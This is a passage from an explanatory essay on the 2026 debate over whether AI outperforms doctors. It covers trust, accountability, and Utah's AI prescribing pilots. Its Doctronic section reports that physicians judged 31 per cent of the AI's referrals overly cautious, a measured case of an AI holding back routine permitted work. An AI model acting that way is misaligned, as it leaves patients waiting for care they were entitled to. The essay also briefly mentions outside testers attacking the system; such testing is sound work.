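5. Such claims therefore harm patients.

The groups' conclusion also depends on the assumption that lost trust does more harm than finding doctors' mistakes does good. A patient who hears Kennedy and consults a chatbot may trust her doctor a little less, but she may also learn that the doctor overlooked something. The groups gave no estimate of either effect.

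### Judging a patient in context

The physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make the case for context more fully than the joint statement does. They don't dispute AI's accuracy, and both worked on Goh's trial, in which GPT-4 alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They argue that a diagnosis may have a correct answer, but the decision about what to do next often doesn't. They write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", because guidelines rest on trials, and real patients often have several diseases at once, difficult lives, or goals that the trials didn't measure.

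For example, X-rays might show that the woman with the painful knee needs a new joint. But if her husband has dementia and she can't leave him for the weeks of recovery, an injection and a walking stick may be the better plan this year.

The best objection is that doctors often miss this kind of information. In 2010 Saul Weiner and colleagues reported an experiment in which actors posing as patients visited 111 internists and hinted at problems in their lives. One had worsening asthma and mentioned he had lost his job. A good doctor would have asked whether he could still afford his inhaler, and prescribed a cheaper one rather than a higher dose. The internists followed up only about half of these hints. They provided error-free care in 73 per cent of the simple visits, but in only 22 per cent of those where the right plan depended on the patient's circumstances.

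So doctors can judge patients in context, but they frequently don't. A developer could instruct a chatbot to ask every patient about money and family, and it would never skip the question for lack of time. But it would still depend on the patient's answer. The actors gave their hints in ordinary conversation, and a chatbot's user may not bother to type such remarks.

The groups also invoked "the humanity of clinical practice". The evidence favours AI on one part of that, kindness in writing. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues compared physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from an online forum. Raters judged 45 per cent of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the physicians'. The raters were health professionals, not patients, and ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long, which may have made them seem kinder. But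 a 2025 review by Howcroft and colleagues also found that AI tended to be rated more empathetic in 13 of 15 studies.

Patients seem to agree. In Cavalier and colleagues (2025), Duke University patients who were shown replies to medical messages slightly preferred the ones AI had drafted, but they were less satisfied with a reply if they were told AI had written it. Patients apparently value a kind message partly because they believe a person took the trouble to send it. These studies tested written replies, whereas doctors comfort patients largely in person.

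### Answering for a decision and being good at making it

Being accountable for a decision is different from being good at making it. A surgeon who botches an operation and honestly explains to the family what went wrong is accountable, but she still did the job badly. A laboratory machine can measure potassium almost perfectly, but the laboratory's director, not the machine, is accountable for the results. Evidence that AI is more accurate therefore can't refute a claim about responsibility, and a doctor's willingness to take responsibility doesn't show that her diagnosis is right.

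Physicians' organisations tend to treat expertise and responsibility as one thing. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, says patients will rely on physicians for "the synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. Synthesis and discernment are skills that researchers can test for in an AI, and that future models may well have more of, but accountability is a relationship between people, which an AI cannot gain by scoring well on tests. The AMA has also devoted a separate report to accountability, *AI and the Practice of Medicine: Examining Accountability and Responsibility in the AI Era*.

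Parsons and Rodman expect AI to keep improving the information behind decisions, but they see the doctor's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the result. To fill that role, they argue, the doctor must still reason about the decision and have a stake in how it turns out. By that standard, a doctor who approves 200 AI-drafted visits a day doesn't own the decisions she signs for, and her signature alone doesn't meet the physician groups' own ideal.

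They also make a claim about quality, writing that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That is probably true, but the difference isn't always an improvement. Doctors who fear blame order scans that patients don't need, and a doctor who wants to keep a patient happy may prescribe an antibiotic for a cold. If an AI with nothing at stake chooses the right treatment more often than doctors do, having a stake can't be necessary for choosing well.

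The moral claim that somebody owes the patient an explanation and an attempt to put things right still stands. Suppose a doctor's decisions injure 20 patients in 1,000 and an AI's injure 10. A patient would be sensible to choose the lower risk over having someone to answer for her injury, but she only has to choose between them if nobody can answer for the AI.

### Whether a company could take the same responsibility

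In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes between legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The distinction helps here because an AI company could take on some of these more easily than others. The table compares a physician with an AI company on more practical points.

| Part of taking responsibility | Physician | AI company |
|---|---|---|
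| Explaining the decision | Can give her reasons, though she may misremember them | Can produce the conversation, but often can't say why the model gave that answer |
| Compensating the patient | Usually through her insurer | Could often pay more than a doctor, if the law or a contract obliged it to |
| Facing discipline | A state board can suspend her licence | Normally has no medical licence to lose, though regulators or courts may restrict the product |
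| Preventing a repeat | Can change how she treats her own patients | Can change the model for everyone who uses it |
| Staying with the patient | May see her again next month | Could employ someone to do so |

A company does better than an individual doctor on compensation and on preventing a repeat. Hospitals already take responsibility for work that no single employee controls, so individual doctors are not the only ones who can answer for care. A company could do most of what is in the table if it employed clinicians to face patients and accepted the costs.

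At present, AI companies mostly decline to take responsibility for their chatbots' advice, as OpenAI's answer to the Florida lawsuit showed. The physician groups are therefore right that doctors take a responsibility that chatbot makers don't, but this difference comes from the companies' choices and the law more than from AI itself.

Doctors don't answer for everything either. Vaidya reports that the AMA, in its liability proposal, argued that they shouldn't have to when much of an AI's design and use is outside their control. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of Agyei's cases, shows why that is reasonable. It was a program in hospital record systems that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that it missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis there, while raising alerts for 18 per cent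 of all patients in hospital. A doctor on the ward could see the alerts but couldn't calculate how many patients the program missed. The developer built it, hospitals switched it on, and nobody outside the hospitals had to check it. Agyei calls such a gap an "accountability vacuum", meaning that responsibilities exist on paper but nobody clearly carries them out.

A doctor's accountability can also be weak in practice. Researchers who examined New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured through negligence had filed a malpractice claim. Many of the others presumably never learned that anyone had made a mistake.

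### How much care depends on trust

Patients who distrust their doctor may withhold embarrassing symptoms, skip medication or not come back. The Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians, one of the six signatories, centred an August ethics paper on patients' trust. According to RheumNow, the college wants the patient-physician relationship to remain the "organizing principle" of care.

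The research supports this less firmly than doctors usually assume. Johanna Birkhäuer and colleagues (2017) combined 47 studies of trust in health professionals. Patients who trusted them more were more satisfied, reported fewer symptoms and a better quality of life, and behaved somewhat more healthily. Trust was practically uncorrelated with objective measures of health, such as laboratory results. Most of this research is correlational, so it can't show whether trust improves care or good care leads patients to trust.

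Trust may matter a lot for some decisions. Roy Perlis and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 440,000 American adults over four years and found that those with the most trust in physicians and hospitals were much more likely to have been vaccinated against COVID-19 and flu. This is also a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because a healthy person who accepts a vaccine has to rely almost entirely on someone else's word.

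Kennedy's defenders can reply that trust should depend on accuracy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. If the woman with the painful knee trusts a doctor who hasn't found the note about her reaction to ibuprofen, her trust puts her in danger. On this view, a true statement that lowers undeserved trust helps patients, and doctors who want to regain that trust should look for such notes.

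The reply is sound, but it requires patients to know when their doctor is wrong. In Bean's experiment, people could hardly tell an LLM's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. A general claim that AI knows more than doctors lowers trust in good and bad advice alike. A patient who hears it doesn't learn which of her doctor's decisions to question, so she might stop taking a medicine she needs and keep taking the one that is harming her.

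### What surveys of trust show

Americans' trust in doctors had fallen a long way before Kennedy spoke. Gallup asks people each year to rate the honesty and ethics of various professions, and Perlis's team asked how much they trusted physicians and hospitals. KFF asked whether people trusted their own doctor and the main federal agencies to make the right health recommendations. The agencies included the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency within HHS. In January 2026, the polling firm SSRS asked 1,007 adults whether they were open to AI in their care, according to Becker's Physician Leadership.

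| What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' honesty and ethics are high or very high (Gallup) | 77% (2020) | 53% (2024) |
| "A lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals (Perlis) | 71.5% (April 2020) | 40.1% (January 2024) |
| Trust their own doctor (KFF) | 93% (June 2023) | 85% (January 2025) |
| Trust the CDC (KFF) | 66% (June 2023) | 61% (January 2025) |
| Trust the FDA (KFF) | 65% (June 2023) | 53% (January 2025) |
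| Open to AI in their own care (SSRS) | 52% (2024) | 42% (January 2026) |

The questions differ too much to calculate exact gaps between rows, but people clearly trust their own doctor far more than doctors in general or federal agencies. Kennedy compared AI with "any doctor in the country", which includes patients' own doctors, and trust in them may be harder to shift.

AI can't be the main cause of the decline. Gallup's rating had already dropped to 62 per cent by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, and the pandemic is a much more likely explanation. Federal agencies have not gained the trust that doctors lost. In September 2025, seven months after Kennedy took office, KFF found that 50 per cent of adults trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines, down from 63 per cent two years earlier.

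The fall in openness to AI is probably real. It was ten points, and if the 2024 sample was about as large as the one in 2026, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about four and a half. The share who believed AI could make health care more efficient also fell, from 64 to 55 per cent. The doubtful figure on health decisions made with AI alone comes from the same survey, but whatever was wrong with that figure matters less for a trend, as long as the pollsters asked the question the same way both times.

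So people were becoming warier of AI in their care while consulting chatbots more often themselves. Someone may be happy to ask a chatbot about a rash and still object to a clinic using one to decide her treatment, because in the first case she controls what happens next.

### What happens when people hear that AI is better

An experiment by Christopher Robertson and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to a claim similar to Kennedy's. They asked about 2,700 American adults to imagine needing a diagnosis and choosing between a human specialist and an AI clinic. Some read that their own primary care doctor had told them AI was proven to be more accurate. The odds of choosing the AI clinic were 1.48 times as high in that group. If 45 in 100 people would choose AI without the message, about 55 would choose it with the message.

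So the claim can change what people choose. But Robertson's participants heard it from their own doctor, whom most patients trust. Kennedy is a politician many Americans don't trust, so his remark may have had little effect beyond his supporters.

Other experiments found resistance to AI. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. Forty per cent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26 per cent when a computer would, even though the students had read that the two were equally accurate. Participants in their later experiments worried that a machine would neglect what was unusual about them, a concern that the physician groups also raise in their argument about context. In 2024 Moritz Reis and colleagues gave 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People who believed AI had been involved, even alongside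 a physician, thought the advice less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

None of these experiments measured whether patients stop following their own doctor's advice, as the six groups fear they will. Robertson's participants chose where to get a diagnosis, and someone can prefer an AI clinic for a rare disease and still take the blood pressure pills her doctor prescribed. To test the groups' prediction, researchers could show some patients Kennedy's remark before an appointment, show others a neutral text, and later compare how many told the doctor everything and filled their prescriptions. The groups' case would be much stronger if the patients who saw the remark did worse on these measures, and stronger still if those patients also got sicker.

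The closest evidence is the experiment Shannon described, in which people thought a simulated doctor was lazier after an AI disagreed with her. This suggests that an AI disagreeing with a doctor could damage trust more than a speech does. If so, silence from officials would protect trust in doctors only until patients started checking their doctors' advice with AI.

### Doctors who use AI

The six groups aren't opposed to AI, and their members use it heavily. The AMA reports that 81 per cent of physicians use AI in their practice, up from 38 per cent in 2023, though Becker's Physician Leadership describes the figure as "awareness or use", which would be a looser measure. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that the average physician now has 2.3 uses for AI. In a November survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, more than half of the physicians said they used AI daily, according to Vaidya.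 They also worried about its accuracy and its effect on trainees.

The most common use of AI that doctors reported in the AMA's survey was summarising medical research and standards of care. This is awkward for the joint statement because it means doctors turn to AI above all to become better informed. It supports Kennedy's claim about general medical knowledge, where his case was already strongest. Doctors can reply that they use AI as a reference, as they would a library, and that being a useful reference does not qualify it to treat patients.

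The groups accept AI only if a physician stays in charge. Littrell reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, sees potential in these tools only within a care plan that a physician governs. In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted policies that call AI an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The policies also cover insurers that use AI to decide whether to pay for treatment. Doctors and patients are often on the same side in disputes with insurers, so the demand for human oversight does not only protect doctors from competition.

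Whyte put the case for keeping doctors more bluntly to Owens, asking whether anyone would really want to go to an emergency room with chest pain and "be treated by an LLM". Most people today would probably say no, but their answer is evidence of what patients prefer, which could change if LLMs prove safer.

Patients may trust doctors less for using AI. In 2025 Reis and colleagues showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious doctors. People rated a doctor who mentioned using AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than one who didn't, even when the doctor used it only for paperwork. The groups therefore can't protect trust just by keeping a physician in charge. They also have to persuade patients that a doctor who consults AI is being careful, and Kennedy's praise of AI might help them do that.

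### Who stands to gain

AI companies and investors such as Khosla stand to profit if people believe Kennedy. Littrell, citing *The Epoch Times*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI helped sponsor the summit.

Physicians gain if people believe the joint statement. Many practices earn a fee for each visit, so they lose income when a chatbot replaces a visit. The AMA also owns the codes that American doctors use to bill, and it earns far more from royalties than from membership dues.

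Physicians have authority at stake as well as money. Under a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026), the association would draft laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care. The AMA's August framework gives physicians a central role in defining which responsibilities should remain "physician-led". They should be consulted because they know the work best, but they would also be deciding how much competition from AI to allow.

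Kennedy and the medical associations were already in open conflict over vaccines. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, and the AMA's delegates called on him to reverse the decision. The next month, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Physicians, two of the six signatories, joined a lawsuit over his changes to COVID-19 vaccine recommendations. The AMA has since criticised his appointments to the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends screening tests and other preventive care, as a "significant departure" from the panel's traditional membership.

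Each side therefore had a reason to want the public to trust the other less. The associations that oppose Kennedy on vaccines lose influence if patients believe that a chatbot knows more than any doctor, and Kennedy loses some influence if they believe he has insulted their doctors.

None of this shows who is right. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that doctors should check their diagnoses with AI, and an AI salesman tells her they should. If he was 95 per cent likely to say so whether or not it was true, his remark is not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 40 per cent. She would be wrong to lower it merely because he profits. The same applies to the AMA if it would have objected to any comparison that put doctors second. Evidence that others can check, such as Microsoft's test results or Robertson's experiment, can still give her reason to change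 her mind, although she should look more closely at how it was produced if the source has an interest in the result.

A remark is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, as Altman's did when he said he wanted a doctor involved in his own care. The AMA likewise wrote in its framework that its objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Parsons and Rodman, both practising doctors, accept that AI can already match or beat their colleagues at diagnosing from written cases and records.

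## Who may practise medicine

In their joint statement, the six physician groups accepted AI as a support for physicians but objected to suggestions that it should replace their expertise. Many products that companies were testing in 2026 fall between those two roles. The most closely watched are in Utah, where AI has begun to renew prescriptions under doctors' supervision and, since October, to write new ones for acne.

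### From support to replacement

An AI system can have more or less control over a clinical decision. The table sets out five degrees, with a product for each.

| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | AI finds or summarises facts, and a clinician decides | Scout, Duke's record search tool |
| Recommends | AI proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician decides | The Cedars-Sinai system that drafts advice for online visits |
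| Acts with approval | AI prepares an order, which takes effect once a physician approves it | Doctronic's prescription renewals, phase one |
| Acts with later review | The order takes effect at once, and a physician checks it afterwards | Nolla's acne prescriptions, stage two |
| Acts alone | The decision takes effect, and no physician routinely checks it | LumineticsCore, an eye test for people with diabetes |

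The first three rows are forms of hybrid care, and the last two are autonomous AI care.

The federal government already permits some AI to act alone. The FDA authorised LumineticsCore in 2018, under the name IDx-DR. A clinic worker photographs the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether diabetes has damaged them enough to need an eye doctor's attention. No doctor reads the photographs. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software correctly identified 87 per cent of those with such damage and 91 per cent of those without it. Simpler machines have acted alone for much longer. Implanted defibrillators have shocked patients' hearts since the 1980s without a doctor approving each shock.

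Each of these devices makes one kind of decision, so its maker can measure how often the device is wrong. An LLM can respond to almost any medical question, which makes it more useful and much harder to test.

The scale leaves out what patients do on their own. A chatbot that tells someone at home that her chest pain is heartburn is only making a recommendation, but no doctor reviews it. Nolla's AI has more formal control in stage two, but a physician reviews every case. Prescribing requires legal authority, unlike most chatbot advice, so the law regulates an acne cream more closely than advice about chest pain.

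### Prescription renewals

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive particular rules so companies can test AI products. This arrangement is called a regulatory sandbox. On 6 January 2026 the state announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology start-up whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions.

The AI asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is still working. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no injections. The AI can't renew controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

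Doctronic is supposed to earn more freedom in phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, clinicians check renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in phase three they check a random sample, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare instead describes phase two as a check of only 10 per cent of cases. The pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months into the agreement, so the AI had not yet renewed a prescription without a doctor's approval.

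The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and asked the state to suspend it immediately. It argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or may have stayed on an outdated drug for years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, including three physician assistants.

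The state refused the next day. Its officials said the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision, and pointed out that the board has only an advisory role. Physician review answers the complaint about phase one but not about the later phases, which are the reason for the pilot. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), one of the six groups that later answered Kennedy, wrote to the board expressing concern and asking it to press for strong safeguards.

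Both sides can cite Doctronic's first five months of data. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent. If that physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician thought the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, and physicians thought 31 per cent of those referrals were overly cautious.

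For every 1,000 requests, that works out at 720 recommended renewals. The first physician questioned about 65 of these, and about 22 were endorsed by neither physician. Another 87 patients had to wait for a doctor unnecessarily. Overall, the first physician agreed with the AI about 85 per cent of the time. According to Deseret News (2026), Doctronic said at launch that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, but that is a different measure.

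The 97 per cent figure favours the AI because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second opinion could raise the AI's score but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its AI had collected, so they could easily miss facts the AI had not asked about. The state has begun an independent review. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help some of the 87 patients, but it might also add to the 22 doubtful renewals.

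Utah's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who attacked the system had found weaknesses, though officials thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The officials had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about help at night and in several languages.

What the AI should know about the patient is also unsettled. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make Doctronic obtain each patient's existing health record. It compared the pilot with ordinary care, where clinicians often renew prescriptions without seeing the full record. That comparison is fair for judging safety, but it sets a low standard for a product whose main advantage over a hurried doctor should be that it can read the whole record.

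### Acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, six days after Kennedy's remark, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions, which the company says is a first in the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The step is smaller than it sounds, because Americans have been able to buy one effective acne drug, adapalene gel, without a prescription since 2016.

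ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how the program works. An adult in Utah proves her identity, consents, answers a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes she gets a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Prices start at $4.99 a month, and she can message a physician at no extra cost.

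| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | 4 weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Three | No number announced | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Not announced |

Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval to move up a stage. Even if the earlier stages last only their minimum lengths, stage three could not begin before the last days of December, so it is too early for results. If only the first reviewer counted, Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short of Nolla's target.

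The safety test is weaker than the agreement test. Even if none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could be about six in 1,000. Serious harm from an acne cream is probably much rarer than that. The pilot is reasonable mainly because its drugs are mild, and the same test would be far too weak for blood thinners.

Sampling can also miss serious mistakes. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month in stage three and makes five serious mistakes, a 10 per cent sample has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The rule that physicians review every reported side effect would catch some of the rest, but only after the patient has used the drug. It would also miss a patient whose "acne" was another disease that needed different treatment.

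Nolla has to accept more legal responsibility than chatbot makers usually do. Its contract with Utah, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's decisions, and from selling users' health data. The state does not endorse Nolla's product. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford legal scholar, told Marketplace for *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out how to treat a claim, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

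*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots in the state by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona.

### States, the FDA and Medicare

State law usually defines the practice of medicine to include diagnosing, treating and prescribing, and reserves that work for licensed people. Federal law separately requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner for many drugs. Utah can waive its own rules but not this federal requirement. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), by the Associated Press, explains that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The later phases in Utah therefore depend on the FDA continuing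 not to intervene, and it could change its position.

Some people want to change the law. A bill in the House of Representatives, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had approved it and the state had authorised it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has drafted a model state law for autonomous AI providers.

The FDA generally treats software as a device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its advice. That exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. But the makers of general chatbots say they don't intend them for diagnosis, and the FDA decides whether a product is a device largely by its intended use.

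These rules suit a device that does one thing. In August 2026, according to Owens, the FDA issued a discussion paper that considered assessing devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images, much as physicians are assessed. Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) reports that Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel had already proposed in *JAMA* a licensing system for AI. Wachter and Emanuel agree on licensing, though they disagree about how soon AI should work alone.

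A licence would suit AI in some ways. Utah's phases resemble a young doctor's training, in which senior doctors check everything at first and gradually check less. But a company can replace its model after physicians have reviewed 500 of the old one's cases, so regulators would have to decide how large an update should send an AI back to the first phase.

Medicare mostly pays for services that physicians and other recognised practitioners provide, so an AI can't simply send it a bill. It makes exceptions for particular tests, such as the automated diabetic eye exam, which it pays for using a billing code that the AMA's own coding panel created. For several years, the AMA's codes have also divided medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes, the last of which covers AI that reaches its own conclusions.

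### What Kennedy's department has done

HHS was promoting medical AI well before the summit. In December 2025 it asked the public how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The same month, it proposed to stop requiring makers of certified health record software to disclose how their AI tools were built and tested. On 6 January 2026, the day Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors. It said it would not enforce device rules against some products that give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

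The department has also put money into AI through its health research agency, ARPA-H, which launched a programme called ADVOCATE to build AI agents that manage heart disease around the clock. Medicare announced a ten-year experiment called ACCESS, due to start in July 2026, which pays for results in conditions such as high blood pressure rather than for each visit. This suits AI, because a program can check on a patient daily at little extra cost. In six states, Medicare has also brought in companies that use AI to help review requests for certain procedures, though only a human clinician can refuse a request.

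All of these steps came before Kennedy called AI better informed than any doctor, so the remark didn't cause them. A later rule or payment would also be hard to trace to the remark, since officials may have been finishing work they had already begun. The talks Perrone reported between Medicare officials and chatbot companies are probably the most important thing to watch. Kennedy can't license an AI, but regular Medicare payments would give companies a strong reason to ask the states for permission.

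### The AMA's positions in 2026

At the start of 2026, AMA policy left some room for autonomous AI. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution by the Texas physician Roxanne Tyroch, reprints the policy. Under the policy, "with few exceptions", an AI's medical decisions should be open to being overruled by a qualified human, defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Developers of autonomous AI should also accept liability for its failures, as Nolla partly does in Utah.

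The policies that the AMA adopted in June call AI an assistive tool and oppose letting insurers substitute it for physicians' review. They also call for regular audits and for insurers to disclose the reasoning behind refusals. Delegates also considered a resolution telling the association to study the regulation and licensure of autonomous AI, which is quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), a blog's repost of a news report.

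The August framework on physicians' role was more flexible. It accepted that physicians' tasks will change while their responsibility for clinical judgment stays the same. Whyte defended it by telling Owens that he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. This argument could help the AMA's opponents, because a company could use it to claim that an AI which performs a single test needs no medical licence.

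In October the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Under the framework, such AI "must earn clinical authority through evidence" (Bruce, 2026). The AMA also made separate proposals for FDA oversight of generative AI, asking for rules that depend on the risk to patients. These positions seem close to Utah's approach, which starts with mild drugs and loosens supervision as evidence accumulates. The liability framework followed at the end of the month.

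The AMA took a harder line at its November meeting, rejecting physician licences for AI within five months of studying licences for it. It titled its account of the new policy *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

The October and November positions are compatible if AI can earn authority over particular tasks without becoming a physician. A US medical licence is so broad that a dermatologist may legally deliver a baby. No AI has shown that it deserves anything close to that authority. But states also grant narrower permissions, such as letting pharmacists give vaccines, and Utah's agreement with Nolla is much closer to these. Even if the AMA is right about a full licence, it still has to explain why a narrow one would be wrong.

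### Access, cost and other professions

The best argument against the AMA is that many patients are choosing between AI and no care. In a 2022 survey of 15 large American cities, the average wait for a new dermatology appointment was 34.5 days. Nolla offers a plan in 15 minutes for $4.99 a month. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. Such estimates are rough, and the 30 per cent includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a quick renewal won't help. But a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills because nobody answers the clinic's phone is at real risk.

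Critics also point out that the AMA has objected before when others offered to do doctors' work. It has campaigned for years against laws that let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) treat patients without a physician's supervision. More than half the states now have such laws. The AMA has also opposed similar freedom for physician assistants, and objected when their professional body renamed them "physician associates".

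The evidence on nurses is mixed. In 2000 Mary Mundinger and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 1,316 patients to nurse practitioners or physicians for primary care. After six months, the two groups' health was about the same. In 2022 the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied emergency departments for veterans and found that nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 per cent longer and had 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions than physicians' patients. So the AMA's warnings look exaggerated for routine care but reasonable for emergencies. The same could be true of AI, which has done well on common, predictable tasks but has been less reliable in some tests of urgent cases.

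The AMA says its concern is safety. Whyte argues that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" and that patients need a physician who understands them as individuals. The AMA has also argued that physicians train far longer than nurses, and that nurses allowed to practise independently tend to work in the same places as doctors, so rural patients benefit little.

Neither argument about nurses applies easily to AI. An app can reach places that have no doctor, as long as they have a phone signal. Years of training are used as a sign of skill, but regulators can test software's skill directly on thousands of cases. The AMA's stronger argument is about evidence. A shortage of doctors shows that patients need something, but neither the shortage nor five months of data from a company's own reviewers can show that an AI is safe. People without a doctor are also the least able to get help when an AI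 is wrong.

Some of that help could come from other professions. A pharmacy expert quoted by Drug Topics (2026) hoped that Utah would give pharmacists at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as it gives Doctronic. A pharmacist knows what other drugs a patient is collecting and can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's AI can only ask the patient about these things. A pharmacist who checked the AI's renewals at the counter would add an examination that the pilot lacks, in towns where the nearest doctor may be an hour away. But under the AMA's policy, the pharmacist would not count as a qualified human because she is not a physician.
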